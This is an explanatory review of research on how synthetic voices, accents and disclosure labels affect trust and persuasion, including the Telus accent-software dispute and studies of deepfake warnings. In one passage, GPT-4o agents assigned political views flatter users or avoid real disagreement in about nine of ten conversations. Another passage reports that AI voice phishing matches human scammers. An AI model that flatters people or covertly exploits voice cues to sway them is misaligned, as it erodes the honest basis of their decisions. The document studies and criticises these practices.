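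In 2,791 crowdfunding campaigns on Kickstarter, spokespeople whose voices were closer to the average voice raised more money and were more likely to reach their target. An average voice is, by definition, fairly close to many people's own. The effect was weaker for campaigns that Kickstarter's staff had endorsed, which suggests that people rely less on the voice when they have other evidence of quality.

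Hyun and colleagues published a version of this work in 2026. According to the University of Cincinnati's *UC research*, they also analysed more than 7,000 pitches on *Shark Tank*, a television show in which entrepreneurs ask investors for money, and linked success to the similarity between the entrepreneur's and investor's voices. The announcement puts the gain on Kickstarter at "hundreds of dollars per contributor". That figure is hard to believe, because most people on the site pledge far less than that in total.

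The television and crowdfunding data can't show that timbre caused the success. The shape of a voice's spectrum also depends on the speaker's sex and vowels, so two men from Texas will tend to have similar spectral measurements even if their voices have little else in common. Investors who favour people of their own sex or region could produce the same pattern.

The experiments are better evidence. In four experiments in the published version, people listened to advertisements and trusted voices more when they were similar to their own. In the dissertation's laboratory studies, greater similarity also made people more likely to accept a recommendation, whether the recommender was human or an AI simulation of one. These results are fairly good evidence that similarity between individual voices can persuade, but much weaker evidence about accents, because two people's voices can be alike or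 very different whether or not they come from the same place.

Other research looks for ways of speaking that sound honest to everyone. Emmanuel Ponsot and colleagues (2018) used software to vary the pitch of a single spoken word at random and asked listeners which versions sounded trustworthy. Listeners largely agreed on the pitch movement, regardless of the speaker's sex or their own. Louise Goupil and colleagues (2021) found that people judged both certainty and honesty from the same pattern of pitch, loudness and timing, which included a fall in pitch at the end. Speakers of different languages heard this pattern in much the same way.

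This could bring a general cue into conflict with a group marker. An agent that reproduced Liverpool's rising statements might sound familiar to a caller from Liverpool but also, by Goupil's pattern, a little unsure. Removing the rise would make it sound more certain but less local. However, people from Liverpool may hear the rise as normal, in which case the pattern is less general than it seems.

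Maltezou (2025), in *Communication of trustworthiness in human and synthesised speech*, extended this research to a more varied group, using recordings of 96 speakers of different ages, sexes and ethnicities. Pitch, speed and several measures of voice quality affected how trustworthy both human and synthetic voices sounded. Speakers who tried to sound trustworthy succeeded, especially when listeners were unsure which group the speaker belonged to. General cues such as pitch and speed may therefore matter most when group markers are unclear.

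Investment games test whether such impressions affect behaviour. Usually, a player decides how much money to entrust to a partner, the experimenter multiplies it, and the partner decides how much to give back. Ilaria Torre and colleagues used such a game with a voice agent and found that people trusted it more when they could hear a smile in its voice (reported in Pias, Huang and colleagues, 2024, *The Impact of Perceived Tone, Age, and Gender on Voice Assistant Persuasiveness*). This result concerns delivery rather than accent, because a smile doesn't indicate where a speaker comes from.

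Pias and colleagues' experiment varied the tone of synthetic voices as well as their apparent age and gender. They had 335 people imagine shopping with a voice assistant while the voices read product reviews. People were more inclined to follow voices with a positive or neutral tone than those with a negative one. But the negative tone was used only for negative reviews, so the wording may explain some of the difference. The most persuasive voices were those of middle-aged men and younger women, so neither age nor gender had a simple effect. Listeners seem to have reacted to the whole person they imagined.

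Delivery can have a very large effect on what people choose. *The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested synthetic female voices speaking Mandarin. When a voice presented one option in an authoritative manner, the share of participants choosing it rose from 22.7% to 77.3% in a question-answering task, and from 2.9% to 61.7% in a shopping task. The study had only 36 participants, and a voice that stresses one option so heavily may lead them to guess what the experimenter wants. An effect a fifth as large would still be bigger than any the accent experiments have found.

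### Persuasion in conversation

Voices may be good at persuasion because people resist when they notice that somebody is trying to persuade them, and the attempt may be harder to notice in a voice than in words. A listener who would be suspicious of "trust me, I'm from round here" might not be suspicious of an accent that suggests the same thing. The research reviewed in *Voice Persuades* (2019) had mostly studied cues in the wording.

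Busby and colleagues tested apparent gender as a group marker in an unusually large study of live conversation. According to *The Sound of Persuasion*, a summary from their research group, 4,300 people spoke on the phone with AI agents that tried to change their views on a political topic. All the agents worked from the same prompt, and the researchers randomly gave each one a male or female voice. Studies of human persuaders had found that men were more persuasive, but men and women also tend to argue differently. Synthetic voices let the researchers change the apparent gender while keeping the approach to arguing the same.

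The voice's apparent gender made no meaningful difference to persuasion overall, as Dolan (2026) also reports in *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive*. However, female voices, unlike male voices, were less persuasive when they took positions that conflicted with gender stereotypes.

This fits a qualified version of the reputation explanation, in which a marker helps or hurts depending on what the voice is saying. It also shows how an average can hide an effect. For example, a bank might find that a Yorkshire accent makes no difference to total sales, even though it helps sell savings accounts and puts people off share trading. But Busby and colleagues compared male voices with female ones, not matching voices with non-matching ones, so we can learn little about similarity from the overall result.

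In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) show how far a spoken conversation can shift people's views when the AI's voice isn't matched to theirs. They asked 616 people in the UK whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough, on a scale from 0 to 10. Most then talked for about ten minutes to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. For some, the model maintained that feminism had not gone far enough; for others, it maintained that feminism had gone too far or had no assigned position. The remaining participants only recorded their own views.

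Compared with that last group, people moved 0.96 points towards "not far enough" after talking to the model assigned that view, and 0.38 points towards "too far" after talking to the model assigned the opposite view. Even the model with no assigned position shifted them 0.37 points towards "not far enough". Nobody had instructed the models to persuade. The "not far enough" model, which had the larger effect, brought in outside facts or examples in 98% of its conversations and usually engaged with people's reasons, while the "too far" model more often hedged or changed the subject.

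Frantzi and colleagues also looked for sycophancy, which means flattering users or avoiding real disagreement with them, and found it in about nine out of ten conversations. People found sycophantic conversations more pleasant and more persuasive, but sycophancy had no detectable connection with changes of opinion. The researchers didn't assign it at random, and they could have missed a modest effect because so few conversations lacked it. Still, a familiar accent could also make a sales call feel more convincing without making anyone more likely to buy.

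AI systems' greatest advantage in persuasion seems to be the information they provide. Across 18,978 conversations, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than championship debaters and professional canvassers. It raised nearly three times as much for Save the Children as canvassers from a fundraising firm did. The advantage came largely from producing more information more quickly. After coaching, human experts could match an AI limited to human speed and length. A company would probably make its agent more persuasive by improving the agent's arguments than by improving its accent, though it could do both.

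Fraud is a partial exception, because a scammer makes false claims and has to seem believable. *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Verdun and colleagues, 2026) presented scam calls to 4,100 US adults as recordings or transcripts. According to a summary of the study, *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, the best predictor of compliance was how persuasive the caller seemed, regardless of whether people thought the caller was a human or an AI. This finding is close to circular, because anyone willing to comply is likely to describe the caller as persuasive. But it suggests that sounding human is not essential to a scam, which weakens the case for one of the two ways a dialect might help a fraudster.

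### What the experiments varied

None of these experiments changed only the intonation that marks a group in a synthetic voice and measured the effect on trust or persuasion. Those that compared accents changed vowels, consonants and intonation together. Changing a voice's apparent gender alters its overall pitch and much else, and an authoritative or smiling delivery changes intonation without marking a group.

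Gessinger (2021) came closest, in its technique, to testing whether a shared speech style increases trust. The experiment used a simulated dialogue system and varied where the main pitch accent fell in questions beginning with words such as "what" or "where". But it measured whether users copied the pattern, not whether they trusted the system, and the accent placement didn't mark membership of any group. A similar experiment could use resynthesised contours like Jespersen's as the group marker.

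| Study | What differed | Form | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dahlbäck and colleagues | American or Swedish accent | Human recordings | Higher ratings for own accent |
| Niculescu and colleagues | Singaporean or British accent | Recorded prompts | Expected benefit of local accent did not appear |
| Kühne and colleagues | Berlin dialect or standard German | Human voice on a robot | No average difference in trust |
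| Search results at UC Davis | British or American accent, accuracy of statements | Synthetic speech | Smaller gap between accurate and faulty statements with British accent |
| Basoah and colleagues | Own variety or standard English | Text | African American English speakers relied slightly more on standard English |
| Hyun | Similarity of timbre | Human and AI-simulated voices | More trust in similar voices |
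| Torre and colleagues | Audible smile | Voice agent | More trust in an investment game |
| Pias and colleagues | Tone, apparent age and gender | Synthetic speech | Positive and neutral tones more persuasive |
| Zhang and colleagues | Style of delivery | Synthetic speech | Authoritative delivery strongly changed choices |
| *The Sound of Persuasion* | Apparent gender | Live synthetic speech | No overall difference in persuasion |
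| Frantzi and colleagues | Position the model defended | Live synthetic speech | Opinions moved by up to about one point in ten |

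## When trust gained from a voice is unwarranted

Suppose the woman in Barnsley opens the savings account partly because of the Yorkshire accent. That alone doesn't show that the bank has wronged her. Friendly shop assistants also influence people, and the account may suit her. Two tests help show when this kind of influence is a problem. The evidential test is whether the marker makes the speaker's claims more likely to be true. The acceptance test is whether listeners would still let the marker influence them if somebody pointed it out.

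### Whether the accent is evidence

An accent is evidence for a claim if listeners are more likely to hear it when the claim is true than when it is false. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

odds after hearing the accent = odds before × P(accent if the claim is true) / P(accent if the claim is false)

A human accent can pass this test. Suppose a visitor to Barnsley asks a stranger to recommend a pub, and 80% of people who know the town well have a local accent, compared with 20% of everyone else on the street. The ratio is 4, so a visitor who started with even odds that the stranger knows the town should raise them to 4 to 1 after hearing a local accent.

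The bank's agent tells a caller from Barnsley that a particular savings account is the best one for her. If the bank gives the agent a Yorkshire accent on every call from Barnsley, she will hear it whether or not the claim is true. The probability of hearing the accent is 1 in both cases, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the accent should not change her opinion of the claim.

She might more reasonably take the accent as a sign that the agent will understand her own speech. But if the agent uses separate programs to recognize and produce speech, the bank can change its accent without improving its speech recognition.

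Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, set a stricter condition. They treat trust in AI as trust that a system will keep a particular "contract", such as stating a balance correctly. This trust is warranted only if it comes from the system's ability to keep the contract. If engineers could make the system worse without affecting a user's trust, that trust is unwarranted.

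Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a user who trusts an AI model because it has a polished interface. The polish is some evidence of quality, since well-funded developers tend to build both better interfaces and better models. But if an engineer secretly damaged the model, the interface would look the same and the user would trust the model just as much. Jacovi and colleagues therefore call this trust unwarranted, whereas under the evidential test the polish would justify a little trust.

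Like a well-made interface, a convincing regional accent may once have suggested that the developer had taken care over the whole system. Now that Google offers such voices on a menu, the accent is very little evidence of that care. A bank's agent could have one whether or not the rest of the system was carefully built.

Jacovi and colleagues also propose measuring warranted trust by recording how much people trust a system, changing how reliable it is, and recording their trust again. The more their trust changes, the more of it was warranted. The search-results experiment at UC Davis used a similar method, mixing accurate statements with faulty ones. The British accent narrowed the gap between students' accuracy ratings for accurate and faulty statements by a third. If this result holds, the accent reduced warranted trust by a third on this measure.

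The students also had nothing to lose if they believed a false statement. Jacovi and colleagues argue that trust exists only where the user sees a risk, so asking people whether they trust a system with a trivial task doesn't measure trust. That criticism applies to most of the research on accents, which asked people to rate voices they didn't have to rely on.

The main objection to their account is that trust can be at the right level for the wrong reason. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) states that warranted trust will mostly be appropriate, but that trust can be appropriate without being warranted. If the bank's agent is right 95% of the time and the accent leads the woman to trust it about that much, she has made no practical mistake. She may even be better off than a neighbour who distrusts all machines and waits an hour for a human.

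Jacovi and colleagues accept that a trustworthy system can gain unwarranted trust, and that it won't betray the user. But if the bank installs a worse model next month and keeps the accent, a customer who trusts the agent because of its accent will trust it as much as before, whereas one who relied on its record would have some chance of noticing the change. A fraudster who copies the accent also gains the trust that goes with it. Unwarranted trust is therefore best understood as a risk of harm.

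### Whether listeners would accept the influence

The acceptance test comes from different work, on manipulation. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator intentionally and covertly affects someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how that person decides. The influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting the decision.

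Rational persuasion gives people reasons they can examine, and coercion removes their other options. Both are usually open. Deception is one form of manipulation, but a manipulator can also influence people through their emotions or mental shortcuts without giving them a false belief. People who discover that somebody has manipulated them typically feel "played" because they realise they didn't understand their own motives.

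The woman in Barnsley can hear the accent, but it is hidden from her that the bank chose it to match hers, and did so to make her more likely to buy. To find out, she would have to get a cousin in Brighton to ring the same number, then compare the voices they heard. The case would be less clear if the bank used a single Yorkshire voice for every caller, because it wouldn't be aiming the voice at anyone in particular.

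Susser and colleagues argue that once people know about an influence, they can take it into account like any other. This suggests telling listeners about the accent and testing whether they still accept its influence.

In *(Online) Manipulation*, the philosopher Michael Klenk objects that manipulation can be completely open. One of his examples is a father who thinks New York is dangerous and tells his adult daughter all weekend that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she goes. She feels guilty and cancels her trip, although she can see what he is doing. In another, an employee competing for a promotion keeps offering drinks to a rival who is a recovering alcoholic, and makes no secret of the reason.

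Klenk adds that influence can also go unnoticed just because nobody is paying attention to it, without being manipulative. An accent that came with the training data and that the bank never thought about might be an example.

*Rethinking Manipulation* proposes that manipulation is indifferent influence, replacing the earlier term "careless", which wrongly suggested that manipulators are lazy. On this view, a manipulator chooses a method because it works, without caring whether it shows the other person a good reason to act.

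The disagreement affects what disclosure could achieve. Suppose the bank's agent said, "The bank gave me a Yorkshire accent because people round here buy more when they hear one." On the hidden-influence view, the bank would no longer be manipulating the caller, because she would know about the influence. On Klenk's view it still could be, because the accent gives her no reason to open the account and the bank doesn't care whether it does.

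The father's guilt trip is a convincing counterexample. It shows that the acceptance test must require listeners to be willing to let an influence affect them, not just to know about it. The daughter knew about the guilt and gave in to it, but she might well have wished it didn't affect her.

An accent can pass either the evidential test or the acceptance test and fail the other. A Gemini user who picks a Scottish voice because she enjoys it probably accepts its influence on her mood, but the voice is no evidence that Gemini's answers are right. In a job interview, an applicant's accent may be weak evidence of where he went to school, but a fair-minded interviewer would not let it count. The bank's matched accent fails the evidential test. Whether it also fails the acceptance test depends on what callers would say and do if they knew about the matching, which has to be tested by experiment.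 *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, likewise argues that only empirical testing can show whether manipulative technology reduces people's autonomy.

### How much of the influence survives disclosure

In an invented example, three groups of 100 people hear the same financial advice from a voice they know is synthetic. In the first group, the voice has a different accent from the listeners', and 40 people follow the advice. In the second, the voice's accent is matched to theirs, and 52 people follow it. The third group also hears the matched voice, but the experimenter tells them that the accent was matched to theirs and why, and 43 people follow the advice.

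Matching added 12 points (52 − 40). Disclosure removed 9 of them (52 − 43), leaving a gain of 3 (43 − 40). Everyone knew from the start that the voice was a machine's, so learning that can't explain the drop.

With only 100 people in each group, however, a gap of 9 points could easily be chance. The number needed per group to detect a difference between two proportions, p1 and p2, is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

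The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5% when there is no real difference, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the expected size. For 52% against 43%, the formula gives:

n = 7.84 × (0.2496 + 0.2451) / 0.0081 ≈ 480

An experiment with 100 people per group would miss the difference about three times out of four. Detecting the 3-point difference that remained after disclosure (43% versus 40%) would take about 4,200 people per group. A study of ordinary size could therefore show that disclosure weakened the voice's influence, but not whether any influence remained.

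The experiment also has two flaws that more listeners wouldn't fix. One is that an announcement about how a company designed its voice may annoy people and make some of them less cooperative, whatever it says about accents. The experimenter can check this with a control disclosure, a message of similar length that is about as unwelcome but has nothing to do with the accent, such as one saying that software has removed background noise from the line. The table adds invented results for two groups who hear that message.

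| Share following the advice | No message | Noise message | Matching message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmatched voice | 40% | 36% | not applicable |
| Matched voice | 52% | 48% | 43% |

The noise message lowers the result for each voice by 4 points, so the fair comparison is among people who heard a message. Among them, the matched voice gains 12 points (48 − 36), of which 7 remain (43 − 36) and 5 are lost. Without the control, the experimenter would have attributed to the accent a 4-point drop caused by irritation. But detecting the smaller difference of 5 points takes about 1,550 people per group.

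The other flaw is that people can object to an influence that still works on them, as the daughter in Klenk's example may have done. Behaviour alone doesn't show whether the 7 points that remain come from listeners who don't mind being influenced by a familiar accent or from listeners who do mind but can't prevent it.

The experimenter therefore also has to ask whether people endorse the influence. A week before the experiment, so that the voice they later hear can't affect their answers, everyone could fill in a questionnaire on several topics. One question would ask whether they would be content for a company to match its agent's accent to theirs because people are more likely to follow advice given in a matching accent. The experimenter would then look only at the people who said no. If those who heard the matched voice and knew about the matching still followed the advice more often than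 those who heard the unmatched voice and the noise message, the accent was influencing people against their stated wishes. That influence would fail the acceptance test even though it persisted after disclosure.

### The dispute over Telus Digital

A Canadian dispute from spring 2026 shows how the tests apply in practice. Telus Digital, the call-centre arm of the telecoms company Telus, uses Tomato.ai's accent conversion software on offshore agents' calls. On 30 April, an alliance of three unions complained to a parliamentary committee about this kind of software. *Telus Uses AI to Change Agent Accents. Rogers and Bell Won't* (iPhone in Canada, 2026) reports that Telus's rivals Rogers and Bell said they had no plans to use it.

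It isn't clear whose customers hear the altered voices. iPhone in Canada reports that the customers are Canadian, but in HR Reporter's *'The goal is not to erase accents'*, a company spokesman said Telus Digital doesn't currently use the tool on calls with Telus subscribers in Canada. Both reports could be right, since Telus Digital also runs call centres for other companies.

The company's main argument is clarity. On its page about the partnership, TELUS Digital stresses that customers and agents both want to understand each other. The spokesman told HR Reporter that agents repeat themselves less, customers spend less time on calls, and many agents report more positive conversations, but he gave no figures.

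Telus also argues that the software protects staff from harassment. Shawn Zhang, a co-founder of the rival vendor Sanas, makes the same argument. He says his company began after a friend in a call centre lost pay because customers' complaints about his accent went into his performance reviews. Zhang has a commercial interest in this argument, but abuse of this kind is a real problem, and agents taking calls now can't wait for customers to become less prejudiced.

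The three unions, whose alliance represents about 32,000 telecoms workers, complain that the software hides offshoring. Roch Leblanc of Unifor, one of the three, told the committee that masked accents could "mislead Canadians" into thinking they were speaking to someone in Canada. He blamed automation and offshoring for the loss of about 20,000 jobs in the industry over 10 to 15 years, according to HR Reporter's *Using AI to mask accents of call centre agents 'misleading,' says union*. He wants companies to tell customers when AI is involved in a call and when the work has gone abroad. Reevely (2026), in *Accent smoothing AI tools conceal customer service outsourcing, unions allege*, reports the alliance's argument that masking keeps customers from realising that a company isn't hiring Canadians.

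In *Accentism for profit?*, the linguists Molly Babel and Amanda Cardoso object to the practice on behalf of the agents as well as the customers. They call it discriminatory and a "morally dubious misrepresentation of identity", and compare it to glasses that change the colour of people's skin. They also dispute the argument that it makes agents easier to understand, because how strong an accent sounds is a poor guide to how well people understand it. Many agents in India and the Philippines may have spoken English from childhood, and listeners understand an accent better as they hear more of it.

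These points weaken Telus's case without refuting it. A strong accent may be easy to understand, but some customers struggle to understand some agents, and the software might help them. Listeners may also learn an accent in time, but a customer whose internet has stopped working needs to understand the agent during that call.

The result of the evidential test depends on the claim. If an agent in Manila says that a payment has gone through, her accent has no bearing on whether it has. A customer who doubts her because of her accent shows what Jacovi and colleagues would call unwarranted distrust, and the software removes the cause of that error when it removes the accent.

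An accent is, however, real evidence of where an agent works. Suppose that 90% of a company's agents in Canada and 10% of those in Manila sound North American. A North American accent is then 9-to-1 evidence that the agent is in Canada. Once the software makes all the Manila agents sound North American, the accent is almost no evidence of location, but a customer who doesn't know about the software will go on treating it as 9 to 1. The unions are therefore right that the software misleads people, at least those who care where the company employs its staff.

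The acceptance test could settle part of the argument about clarity. Speech doesn't become harder to follow when a customer learns that software has altered it. If calls are shorter and customers are happier because the speech is clearer, those benefits should largely remain after disclosure. If they disappear once customers know that the agent is in Manila and that software has changed her accent, they probably came from customers' beliefs about who was speaking. An experiment would again need a control message.

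Telus has promised clearer disclosure, but the wording it gave HR Reporter refers to tools that improve "voice clarity and transmission quality". Customers who heard only that would think the tools were fixing a bad line, and they couldn't accept or reject an accent change they didn't know about. Christy Zhou Koval, who studies accent discrimination at Queen's University in Ontario, suggests telling callers that the conversation has been "subject to voice processing". That is more candid than saying nothing, but it still doesn't mention accents.

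The acceptance test has a limit when the software protects staff from abuse. A customer who shouts at people with Indian accents would probably reject the software if he knew about it, but his objection shouldn't decide what an agent has to put up with. Susser and colleagues themselves allow that a greater benefit can justify a manipulative practice. The agents' acceptance matters more here. Zhou Koval argues that each agent should be able to choose, since some would feel more confident with the software and others regard their accent as part of their heritage. Zhang also favours letting staff opt out but admits that some of his clients impose the software on everyone.

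The protection may not always work, either. Babel and Cardoso report that customers become more abusive when they recognise an accent as fake, for instance because the agent's words don't fit it. Call-centre agents had already noticed this when they faked accents themselves. Software that changes only pronunciation could create the same mismatch.

Disclosing where agents work would address the unions' complaint about deception, but not their worry about jobs. It would do less to address discrimination. In an interview with Global News, Maura Grossman, a research professor at the University of Waterloo, accepts that unclear calls are frustrating but asks whether companies would alter an Australian or British accent too. If a company changes only Indian and Filipino accents when customers struggle just as much with a broad Glasgow one, clarity can't be its only reason.

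### When people want a marked voice

A ban on all synthetic accents would also remove voices that people have asked for. *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (Sandoval, Acquaye et al., 2025) asked 104 Black Americans when a chatbot or writing tool should use African American English, in situations ranging from customer service to completing the user's own text messages. Participants could choose standard English, African American English, automatic adaptation to the user, an option to switch, or no preference.

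In most answers, people favoured either standard English or the option to switch. They preferred standard English in formal settings, including email, and were more open to African American English in casual ones. They found automatic adaptation, the nearest equivalent to voice matching, more acceptable for text messages than elsewhere. That makes sense, because a tool that completes a text message is writing as the user, whereas a customer-service bot that adopts the same dialect suggests a speaker with that identity when there is none.

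The participants knew which marker they were judging, so their answers bear directly on the acceptance test. Their answers suggest that people mind a group marker less when they can choose to turn it on. But the survey covered only text, and people may feel differently about a voice. What people say they want may also differ from what influences them.

Sandoval and colleagues also had 228 Black Americans judge passages written by people and by three language models, without telling them which was which. The researchers first gave the models a few genuine examples of African American English. Continuations of real interviews by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini scored 1.01 on a scale from −2 to 2 for sounding like something a Black American would say, compared with 0.39 for the speakers' own words. On average, judges didn't find the models' writing mocking or offensive, except for Meta's Llama 3's imitations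 of social media posts, which scored 0.14 for mockery, a slight "yes".

A model that scores higher than the real speakers may be overdoing the dialect. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models used too few of the dialect's grammatical features and relied on stereotypes about Black people's upbringing, though in a very positive tone. Models could still score higher than real speakers if they make up for the missing grammar with slang. In Sandoval and colleagues' study, one of the passages that a judge found most mocking combined a tough neighbourhood with "you feel me?". So even someone who chooses to hear their own dialect may get a caricature of it.

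People who can't speak, or can't speak clearly, have the strongest claim to a voice with group markers, because the synthetic voice is how others hear them. In *Me, Myself, and My Voice*, Weinberg, Hong and colleagues (2026) surveyed 53 people who communicate through speech-generating devices. Three-quarters rated it important (4 or 5 on a five-point scale) that the voice reflect their cultural identity. Their ratings of how easy the voice was to personalise averaged only 2.71.

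Respondents born outside the United States were less satisfied with their voices (2.70) than those born there (3.58). Non-binary respondents were also less satisfied than men and women, and some complained that they had to choose between very masculine, very feminine and children's voices. An Australian wanted a gender-neutral voice from their own city that could swear "with the right twang".

The sample is small and 81% American-born. The researchers received 692 responses but kept only 53, because most of the rest appeared to come from bots or from people who didn't use such devices. This screening may have excluded some genuine users, and the comparison by birthplace includes only ten people born abroad.

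Weinberg's own experience illustrates the ratings. He lost his speech at fifteen in Argentina, where the available Spanish voices came from Mexico or Spain and made him feel like an outsider among his friends. More than ten years later, he used software to generate an Argentine voice and felt represented for the first time since losing his own. After ElevenLabs updated its model, his accent sometimes changed mid-sentence.

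His Argentine voice passes the evidential test for what an accent normally conveys, because a listener who concludes that he is Argentine is right, whereas the Mexican voice would have misled them. Like any accent, his is not evidence that he is right about savings accounts. Unlike him, the call-centre agent in Manila loses her own accent if her employer insists on the software.

Some people don't want a voice that reflects who they are accurately. One respondent liked the idea of confusing people about their gender. That may mislead listeners, but people who speak with their own voices can also play with how they sound, and a stricter rule for people who use a device would be hard to justify.

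Some members of the public make a similar distinction. *New research reveals Australians’ concerns about authenticity and trust in Voice AI* (Nickels, 2026) describes a pilot survey of 61 Australians about synthetic voices in the media. Many said they felt "disappointed and cheated" when they realised a voice was AI, though they were less worried about fiction than about factual programmes. One thought that anything worth expressing should come from a human, except in the case of "a prosthetic for someone who can't speak". The sample wasn't representative, and the survey covered AI voices in general rather than accents. It doesn't show how many respondents would mind a local accent on a bank's phone line if they already knew the speaker was a machine.

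## Whether telling listeners changes their response

Suppose the bank's agent announces at the start of every call that it is an AI. The woman in Barnsley might stop believing she is talking to a person. She might also trust the agent less, or be less likely to open the savings account. These are separate effects, since experiments have found each of them without at least one of the others.

### Believing a label and resisting a message

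Gallegos and colleagues, in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), gave people written messages about public policies that were labeled as written by an AI, labeled as written by a human, or not labeled. Of the people who saw a label, 94.6% believed it. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. The labels made no significant difference to that shift, to how accurate people thought the messages were, or to whether they meant to share them.

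These readers learned who or what had written the message and were persuaded anyway. That isn't necessarily a mistake, because the quality of an argument for a policy doesn't depend on who or what wrote it.

Disclosure can also lower trust without changing influence. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people who learned that an AI had written some advice rated the source as less competent but were just as willing to use the advice. A researcher who had asked only about competence would have concluded that the disclosure worked.

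The third combination, less influence without a change in belief, comes from research on deepfakes, videos that use AI to show people saying or doing things they never said or did. For *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) made a one-minute video in which a fictional local official admits in a bar to taking a bribe. Before watching the deepfake version, some people read a warning that the video was a deepfake, others read only that deepfakes exist, and others read nothing. A control group watched a version in which slot machine noise drowned out the confession.

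Everyone then rated whether the official was guilty and whether the video was a deepfake, from −3 (definitely not) to 3 (definitely yes). The table gives the averages from the second of three experiments.

| What people saw | Official is guilty | Video is a deepfake |
|---|---|---|
| Confession drowned out | −0.29 | 0.00 |
| Deepfake, no warning | 2.14 | 0.27 |
| Deepfake, general warning | 0.73 | 0.18 |
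| Deepfake, specific warning | 0.62 | 1.88 |

The general warning did not make people more likely to think the video was fake, but it lowered their ratings of guilt almost as much as the specific warning did. Clark and Lewandowsky think the general warning may have made people less certain about video evidence in general.

Neither warning completely removed the video's influence. Without a warning, the confession raised the guilt rating by 2.43 points (from −0.29 to 2.14). With the specific warning, the increase was 0.91 points, so more than a third of the influence remained. Even people who read a warning and said the video was fake gave an average guilt rating of 0.43, well above the control group's.

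Some of that remainder may come from the set-up. The official was a fictional character, and viewers may have treated the confession as part of his story even when they knew the video was a fake. Clark and Lewandowsky say they can't rule this out. The groups were also small, with 34 to 48 people each.

Of the 28 people who saw the specific warning and agreed that the video was a deepfake, only 12 mentioned the warning when they explained why, while 20 mentioned something about the video itself, such as a visual defect. A good synthetic voice has few noticeable defects, so listeners might have to rely on the label alone. But the readers in Gallegos and colleagues' experiment also had only a label, and nearly all of them believed it.

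Making the person in a video look less believable doesn't seem to help much either. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, the deepfake showed a witness accusing someone of a crime. Giving viewers further reasons to doubt the witness did not make the warning more effective.

The deepfake warnings probably reduced influence more than the labels on policy messages because they gave people a reason to doubt the claim itself. A fake confession is not evidence of guilt, but a policy argument is no weaker because software wrote it. Like the policy labels, the bank's announcement would give the caller no particular reason to doubt the savings account's interest rate, though it would give her a good reason to stop thinking that the speaker grew up near her.

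### Telling people what AI can do

A fraudster won't announce that a voice is synthetic, so Kirk tested whether general information could make people more careful. His study, *Vigilance towards AI voices can be nudged through a change in 'MINDSET'*, consisted of two experiments, each with 150 Scottish participants who read a short message and then judged whether voices were human or AI.

In the first experiment, a message explaining that AI can authentically reproduce Scottish accents and dialects significantly reduced the number of "human" answers. Kirk's study materials also list a "negative" message about AI's capabilities, presumably one that played them down. In the second experiment, some participants read a warning about the risks of AI deception, and others read the same warning with the information about accents. Only the combination had a measurable effect.

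This supports Kirk's view that dialects sound human because people don't expect machines to speak them. If people had simply been careless, a warning to take care should have helped.

According to Abertay University's *Research underpins need for public awareness campaign to tackle AI-driven fraud*, the messages made people more cautious but no better at recognising which voices were human. In signal detection terms, this is a change in bias without a change in sensitivity.

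News coverage can obscure the difference. Quinn, in *Too Authentic to be Synthetic*, writes that Kirk was able to "pretty much double" how often people recognised synthetic voices. That is a journalist's paraphrase, and such a doubling would not necessarily mean that listeners had become better at telling AI from human voices. The hypothetical listener from the earlier example recognised 41 of 100 AI clips in a local dialect and wrongly called 23 of 100 human clips AI. If a message doubled the 41 to 82 but left sensitivity at 0.51, the listener would also wrongly call 66 of 100 human clips AI, and the overall score would fall from 59% to 58%.

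Whether this is worth having depends on how people act on their suspicion. If a customer in Dundee hangs up and rings the number on her bank card, a genuine clerk loses a few minutes, but a fraudster's call fails. If she refuses to deal with callers who sound local, she shuts out honest people with Dundee accents, who belong to the community the message is meant to protect.

Clark and Lewandowsky recommend avoiding general warnings, because theirs also made people doubt a real video of the confession, lowering its average guilt rating from 2.18 to 1.49. Kirk, by contrast, wants banks and phone companies to include information about AI accents in their security messages. Kirk's advice seems better for phone fraud, because nobody can attach a specific label to a criminal's call and a customer can check a caller by ringing back. Somebody watching a video of a confession usually has no similar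 way to check it.

In an earlier experiment with video, suspicion also spread to real recordings. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, from 2023, people watched four real videos and one deepfake after a warning that at least one was fake. Only 21.6% flagged just the deepfake, and nearly half flagged more than one video. Still, those who flagged just one must have been right about two times in five, compared with one in five by guessing, so they had some ability to spot the fake.

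Training has achieved little so far, though it might seem a better answer than a message because it aims to improve listeners' ability to tell AI speech from human speech. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* reports that brief training changed listeners' brain responses to AI speech but didn't make them any better at distinguishing it from human speech.

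Kirk measured only what people thought the voices were, so it is unclear whether his messages would reduce the amount of money people lose. They might not, because in Heiding and colleagues' scam calls, people's willingness to comply didn't depend on whether they thought the caller was human.

### A label that vouches for the source

Erscoi and Kinnunen also tested the effect of reassuring listeners, using the same 47 people who marked artificial-sounding speech for them. They chose about half of the recordings at random, regardless of whether the speech was real, and added a note that the audio came from a verified source.

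The researchers varied two other cues at the same time. They told some participants that the audio came from a promising new technology and others that a malicious actor was targeting the platform. They also showed each participant either pleasant or unpleasant pictures before the recordings. None of the three cues had a reliable overall effect on how much synthetic speech people found or on how they rated its quality.

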